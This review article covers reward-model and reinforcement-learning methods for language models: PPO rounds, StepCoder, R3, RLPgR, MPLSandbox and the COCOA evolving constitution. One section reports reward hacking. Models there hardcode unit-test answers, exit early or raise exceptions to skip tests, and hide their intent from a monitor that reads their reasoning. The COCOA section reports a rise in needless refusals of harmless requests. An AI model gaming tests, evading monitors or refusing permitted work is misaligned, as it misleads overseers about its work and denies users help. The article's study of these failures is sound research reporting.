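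The team ran several rounds of PPO on seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, adapting the reward model before each new round. Human judges compared the resulting policies with the SFT model on 100 prompts per dataset. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses; the rest were ties.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 – 20 | 44 – 17 | 54 – 30 |
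| 2 | 63 – 9 | 65 – 8 | 57 – 31 |
| 3 | 72 – 6 | 69 – 2 | 63 – 22 |
| 4 | 68 – 5 | 65 – 12 | 77 – 16 |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 69 – 19 |

The policy improved for three rounds on dialogue and four on summarisation. The win rate then fell slightly on all three datasets, and GPT-4's judgments showed the same pattern. With 100 prompts, a drop of four points could easily be chance, but the improvement since the first round is too large to be chance.

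The human judges preferred MetaRM to ordinary PPO by 58% to 18% on harmlessness, 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summarisation. MetaRM also beat Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Dou and colleagues used MetaRM's best round for these comparisons, which gives it some advantage.

The problem also affects methods like DPO, because their preference pairs stay fixed while the policy changes. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, a paper at ICLR 2026, uses a small additional model during training to coordinate the generation of new data with the policy's current state. MetaRM also generates new answers but does not compare them to decide which is better. This saves work, but no new judgment can correct an error in the original preferences.

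### Reward models that neglect the prompt

Training only weakly pushes a reward model to use the prompt, because both answers in a preference pair respond to the same one. If the better answer is usually more fluent or detailed, a model can predict most labels from the answers alone. It may then give a high score to a well-written answer to a different question.

*Lost in the Context* (ACL 2025), with Dou as first author, examined how reward models use attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights earlier tokens when it processes a new one. The models often gave only a small share of their attention to the prompt and frequently overlooked the parts that mattered for judging the answer. For example, if one sentence in a long conversation ruled out an answer, the score might barely reflect it.

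The team's method, AttnRM, adds a training objective that directs attention towards the important parts of the prompt. It improved the reward models' predictions of human preferences, including on unfamiliar data, and led to better-aligned policies. The better predictions are stronger evidence for AttnRM than the change in attention is, because a model can attend to a token without using it much to determine the score. A more direct way to test whether a reward model neglects the prompt is to keep the answer, swap in an unrelated prompt and see whether the score falls.

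### Can a benchmark identify a good reward model?

All these methods need a way to compare reward models, and the 200-step checkpoint had already shown that ordinary test accuracy could mislead. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at ICLR in 2025 with Dou as fifth author, introduced a broader test. It covers more than 49 realistic scenarios, because a reward model that does well on one kind of conversation may fail on another.

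RMB includes the usual choice between two answers and a best-of-N test, in which the reward model must pick the best answer from a longer list. The best-of-N test is harder, because a model that orders each pair correctly 90% of the time would rank the best answer above the other four in a list of five only about 66% of the time, if its errors were independent. The test is also closer to how developers use reward models, since a policy in training can find and exploit any bad answer with a high score, even if most bad answers score low.

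Zhou and colleagues found a positive correlation between RMB scores and results on downstream alignment tasks. This makes RMB useful for choosing which reward models to try, but the correlation doesn't guarantee that the higher-scoring of two models will train the better policy. Razin and colleagues proved that the outcome also depends on the policy, because a reward model that separates one language model's answers well can give another model's answers nearly equal scores. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers cannot measure this, so developers still need to test a reward model on answers from the policy they intend to train, and retest it as that policy changes.

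## Rewards from compilers, correct answers and written rules, 2024 to 2026

Reward models trained on human comparisons learned to favour long and confident answers. For some tasks, a computer can check the output more directly, by running a program against its tests or comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one. Nobody has to label preference pairs for these checks, and padding an answer doesn't increase its reward.

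The reward arrives only when the answer is complete, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, and a success does not show which steps led to it. The check can also miss errors, such as a serious bug in a program that passes its tests or faulty reasoning that ends in the right number.

### StepCoder

*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses both difficulties for Python programs. Dou and Yan Liu are equal first authors of the paper, which appeared at ACL in August 2024. The method uses PPO with a fixed reward: +1 for a program that passes all its tests, −0.3 for one that fails any of them, −0.6 for one that crashes and −1 for one that does not compile.

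The model rarely gets the +1 for a long program. If a correct solution needs eight conditional statements and the model gets each one right half the time, the whole program will be right about 0.4% of the time. StepCoder samples 16 programs per problem, so on most problems like this one, none of the 16 would be correct.

The method therefore starts the model near the end of a known correct solution. If the solution has eight conditional statements, the model first receives everything before the seventh and writes the rest. This requires two correct decisions and succeeds 25% of the time. Once the model's recent success rate on the problem passes a threshold, the starting point moves back to the fourth statement, and finally to the beginning, where the model has only the problem description. The number of stages is the square root of the number of conditional statements, rounded up. The update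 ignores the code taken from the known solution.

StepCoder also ignores any code that the tests never ran. For example, suppose postage costs 2 yuan per kilogram, or 3 yuan per kilogram for parcels over 20 kilograms, and the model writes:

```python
def postage(kg):
    if kg > 20:
        return kg + 3
    return kg * 2
```

The third line should multiply by 3, not add it. If the tests only cover parcels of 5 and 12 kilograms, that line never runs and the program earns +1. Ordinary PPO would then tend to make the whole program more likely, including the bug. StepCoder leaves the third line out of the update because it didn't run. The same masking applies when a program fails, so a correct line that never ran isn't made less likely.

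But masking cannot correct the bug, and the program will still get full marks unless a test uses a heavier parcel. This matters in practice because Dou and colleagues examined one real solution in which a test input ran only 75% of the code.

The team built its dataset, APPS+, from APPS, a public collection of programming problems. Some problems had missing inputs, solutions that did not run or wrong expected outputs, so the team ran every problem's tests, checked the problems by hand, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. APPS+ has 7,456 problems with about three tests each.

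The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. All rows use the same 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model. RLTF is an earlier method that also learns from test results.

| Method | APPS+ overall | APPS+ competition level | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.2 | 3.6 | 78.0 | 64.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on APPS+ | 29.8 | 6.4 | 55.5 | 54.8 |
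| Ordinary PPO | 31.7 | 5.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| RLTF | 32.7 | 6.4 | 76.8 | 65.2 |
| Masking only | 34.6 | 7.1 | – | – |
| Backward curriculum only | 35.5 | 8.6 | – | – |
| StepCoder | 36.1 | 8.6 | 78.7 | 67.0 |

Each part of StepCoder helps on its own, but combining them adds only a little to what the curriculum achieves alone. The overall gain over PPO is solid, at 4.4 points on roughly 1,800 test problems. The competition-level gain is weaker evidence because it is only about five problems out of 140. StepCoder solved one more of HumanEval's 164 problems than the original model did.

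Supervised fine-tuning on the APPS+ solutions barely improved the model's performance on APPS+ and lowered its HumanEval score by more than 20 points, while reinforcement learning on the same problems caused no comparable drop. StepCoder still needs those solutions because its curriculum has to start partway through one.

### Working backwards through a solution

The same month, the Fudan group applied the backward idea to reasoning in words, with a method called R3. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and appeared at ICML. Dou is fifteenth of its 21 authors.

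R3 cuts a worked solution at five or six points, usually line breaks, and has the model continue from each. If a solution has six steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, the model reaches the correct answer about 12% of the time from the beginning and 70% of the time from just before the last step.

These different starting points give information about individual steps, even though R3 only checks final answers. If the model usually succeeds when given the first four steps but fails when given only three, it probably struggles with the fourth. The usual way to get such information is to train a reward model that scores each step, but that requires skilled people to label the steps, and the resulting model can be biased.

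Moving the starting point back in stages, as StepCoder does, worked less well here. Performance dropped sharply at each change of stage, which Xi and colleagues attribute to the model overfitting to the easy early tasks. R3 therefore mixes all the starting points throughout training. Across eight reasoning tasks, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters averaged 61.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 62.8% with the staged version and 65.6% with R3. On GSM8K's school maths problems, the scores were 44.7%, 47.7% and 50.5%. The team reported each method's best result during training, so all these figures are somewhat high.

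Removing the easiest starting points from the data made little difference, while removing the hardest ones hurt performance most. This fits poorly with the explanation that starting near the end makes learning possible. The benefit may come largely from practising the middle of a solution.

A check on the final answer also rewards lucky guesses. Two of the eight tasks ask whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, so a model guessing at random would be right about a third of the time. For maths, Xi and colleagues added a small reward for any numerical answer, even a wrong one. R3 scored 50.5% on GSM8K with this reward at 0.2 and 45.4% with it at 0.3. The team suspected that at 0.3 the model was outputting any number just to get the small reward. But the score was also about five points lower at 0.1 than at 0.2, so the experiment does not show that this behaviour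 caused the drop.

### Dividing credit between steps

GRPO credits every token in an answer equally. Shaofan Liu, Tingyi Yang, Dou and colleagues address this weakness with RLPgR (2026, Findings of EMNLP).

RLPgR divides an answer into milestones, each with a self-contained intermediate result, and draws a graph of which milestones depend on which. It then multiplies the answer's advantage by a factor specific to each milestone. If a correct answer has an advantage of +1, a result that the rest of the solution relies on might get +1.2, and a calculation that doesn't contribute to the solution might get +0.8.

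The factor is small and always positive, so it cannot turn a reward into a punishment. This makes it hard for the model to earn a high reward by producing impressive-looking steps, a known risk when each step has its own reward. It also means that training still makes useless steps in correct answers more likely and good steps in wrong answers less likely. On five maths benchmarks, RLPgR was competitive with strong methods that reward either outcomes or steps, a modest result given the added complexity. RLPgR needs a separate eight-billion-parameter model to draw the graphs, and that model learned from a proprietary one.

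GRPO may also need less help assigning credit than RLPgR's design implies. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that GRPO already gives credit to parts of answers when answers in a group share an opening. If two answers begin with the same three steps and only one ends correctly, their advantages of +1 and −1 roughly cancel over the shared steps, so the update mainly affects the steps where they differ. Answers that differ from the first sentence onward don't get this partial credit.

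Other methods find the important steps differently. Junzhe Wang and colleagues (2026), with Dou as fifth author, have a language model judge how useful each round of a web search was, and use that judgement to scale GRPO's advantage. This improved on ordinary GRPO by 5.0% with Qwen3-8B. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a separate project on agents that work in a computer terminal, uses records of which commands read what earlier commands wrote. GRPO lost much of its early improvement late in training, while the new method kept a higher reward. Because these records show what the computer did, they are harder to get wrong than a model's opinion of which steps matter, but maths solutions don't produce them.

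### What the tests caught in 2024

StepCoder still left many runtime errors and wrong outputs, and the team next looked at what kinds of mistakes models make. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, collected programs from seven models for 1,164 Python problems. Dou and Haoxiang Jia are equal first authors. Software engineers spent 2,400 hours sorting 5,072 bugs into three main types and 12 subtypes:

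- **Syntax bugs**, such as an unclosed bracket, which were the rarest.
- **Runtime bugs**, which crash the program, for example by calling a function on the wrong kind of data.
- **Functional bugs**, where the program runs but gives the wrong result. These were the most common, and most came from misunderstanding the problem or getting the logic wrong.

On APPS+, 1.2% of GPT-4's programs had a syntax bug and 39.3% had a functional one. Averaged over all the benchmarks, GPT-4 solved 63.8% of problems and the weakest model, Phi-3, solved 30.9%. On 140 functions taken from new GitHub projects, Claude 3 had the best score, 45.7%. Runtime bugs were more common on these functions because real code handles more complicated data.

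These models came out between December 2023 and April 2024, and their pass rates are now only of historical interest. The finding that the hard part is understanding what the user wants remains more relevant. Deming Ding and colleagues (2026), with Dou as sixth author, built OctoBench, which gives coding agents 217 tasks along with standing instructions about how to work, and scores task completion and instruction following separately. All the models tested were recent enough to work as agents, but the team found a consistent gap between solving the task and following the instructions. Tests of the finished code would miss much of this gap.

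The 2024 study also proposed a repair method that needs no training. The model receives its failed program, the error message and a description of the bug types, then explains what went wrong and rewrites the code. The method fixed 29 of 120 failed GPT-4 programs in the first round and six more in the second.

The 29.2% is the share of failed programs that the method repaired, though Dou and colleagues describe it as an increase in the passing rate. If those 120 programs were typical, GPT-4's overall pass rate would rise from 63.8% to about 74%. Some of that improvement could come just from having more attempts. The method also relies on the benchmark's tests to detect wrong programs, and a programmer with a new problem may not have such tests.

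### A sandbox for running the code

Training a model on test results requires running huge numbers of programs that nobody has read. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) released MPLSandbox, a tool for running them, in *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs*. Dou is one of three equal first authors. MPLSandbox appeared among the ACL demonstrations in 2025, and the delivery company Meituan, where several co-authors worked, has used it for large-scale training.

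The sandbox detects which of eight programming languages a program uses, then compiles and runs it in an isolated container with limits on time, memory and the number of processes. It returns the compiler's messages and test results, along with five kinds of analysis:

- the program's structure
- signs of poor style, such as duplicated code
- possible bugs and security holes
- how much of the program the tests ran
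- how much time and memory each part used

Dou and colleagues tried using it to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, to choose the best of several programs, and to give feedback for self-correction. They report that it improved the generated code in these settings. The analysis of test coverage is particularly useful alongside StepCoder, which can only ignore lines that no test reached. A coverage report identifies those lines so that a person or a model can write tests for them.

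*FullStack Bench* (2024), which introduces a competing sandbox, describes MPLSandbox's feedback as rich but its setup as harder, since each language needs its own service. The paper also notes that programs running in the same container can interfere with each other. In training, this interference could give a program the wrong reward.

### Passing the test without solving the problem

Tests can miss accidental errors, and a model can also learn to write code just to pass them. The 2024 bug study already used the label "test-case-driven code generation" for programs that reproduced the sample inputs and outputs in the problem description and ignored what the function was supposed to do.

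Neither part of StepCoder prevents a model from hardcoding the answers to the unit tests. In the postage example, a model could write "if the weight is 5, return 10" and do the same for 12. Those lines run during the tests, so masking keeps them and training reinforces them. The sample problem that Dou and colleagues print from APPS+ has this weakness, since its unit test repeats an example from the problem description. Hidden tests with different inputs would make hardcoding much harder.

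Models that can control more of their environment have more ways to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned during training to end the program before all the tests had run, or to trigger an exception that skipped them. A second model caught much of this by reading the first one's reasoning. But when the team penalised reasoning that revealed the cheating, the first model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

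*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures how often models cheat on tests. It changes the tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version built from real software projects.

A correct test is a better reward than a learned score only if the model cannot tamper with it or predict it. RLPgR and R3 have the same limitation when they use known answers, since both reward any response that reaches the right number.

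### Rules that change during training

Many requests have no test and no single correct answer. For questions about harm, one alternative is a constitution, a written list of rules that a language model uses to judge another model's answers. People usually write these rules before training. *Governance in Motion* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes COCOA, a system that instead develops the rules from the model's mistakes. Dou is eighth of 13 authors.

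COCOA starts with an empty constitution and 16,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A small model picks the rules most relevant to each prompt, and the model in training, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, receives those rules when it answers. If a judge model finds the answer unacceptable, the judge writes a new rule and Qwen tries again. When the second answer is acceptable, COCOA adds the rule to the constitution and the answer to the training data. It makes these updates after every 1,024 prompts and merges similar rules when the list gets too long.

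The constitution then stays fixed for a round of GRPO. The model writes eight answers to each of 3,000 prompts, and GPT-4o-mini scores them against the relevant rules.

The full system raised the model's score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, from 0.741 to 0.935. Accuracy on Safe-RLHF, which tests judgments about safety, rose from 77.76% to 90.64%. Both results include rules placed in the prompt at test time, and the team's ablations measure the effect of those rules separately. XSTest consists of harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse. Higher scores are better on all three tests.

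| Setting | Safe-RLHF | StrongReject | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.76% | 0.741 | 92.8% |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 87.46% | 0.832 | 88.4% |
| Training, no rules in the prompt | 85.19% | 0.894 | 83.6% |
| Training and rules in the prompt | 90.64% | 0.935 | 82.4% |

On Safe-RLHF, showing the untrained model the rules worked better than training it without them. Training mattered more against jailbreaks, but it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests, with failures on XSTest rising from about one in 14 to more than one in six. Huang and colleagues call this a good balance, but refusing usually satisfies rules about harm, so a reward based on those rules does little to discourage needless refusals.

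COCOA's own training needs no human annotations, as the team emphasises, but human judgments helped shape both the starting model and GPT-4o-mini. The judge can also miss a violation if the small model selects the wrong rules, and the team found that the small model sometimes chose rules that were worded like the prompt but not really relevant.

In COCOA, a language model revises the constitution and nobody has to approve a new rule, so if the judge has a mistaken idea of what is harmful, the mistake can become a rule and then a reward. *Living constitutions* (2026), which proposes involving the public in writing a country's AI constitution, warns that a constitution that is too fluid loses its function, and asks who should look after it once it exists.

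Programs also can't check the answer when the task is to write a long research report. Changze Lv and colleagues (2026), with Dou as fifth author, train a model to write a separate list of grading criteria for each question. These criteria worked better than generic ones, both for predicting which report people preferred and for training systems to write reports. The team went back to collecting human preferences between pairs of reports to teach the model what good criteria look like.
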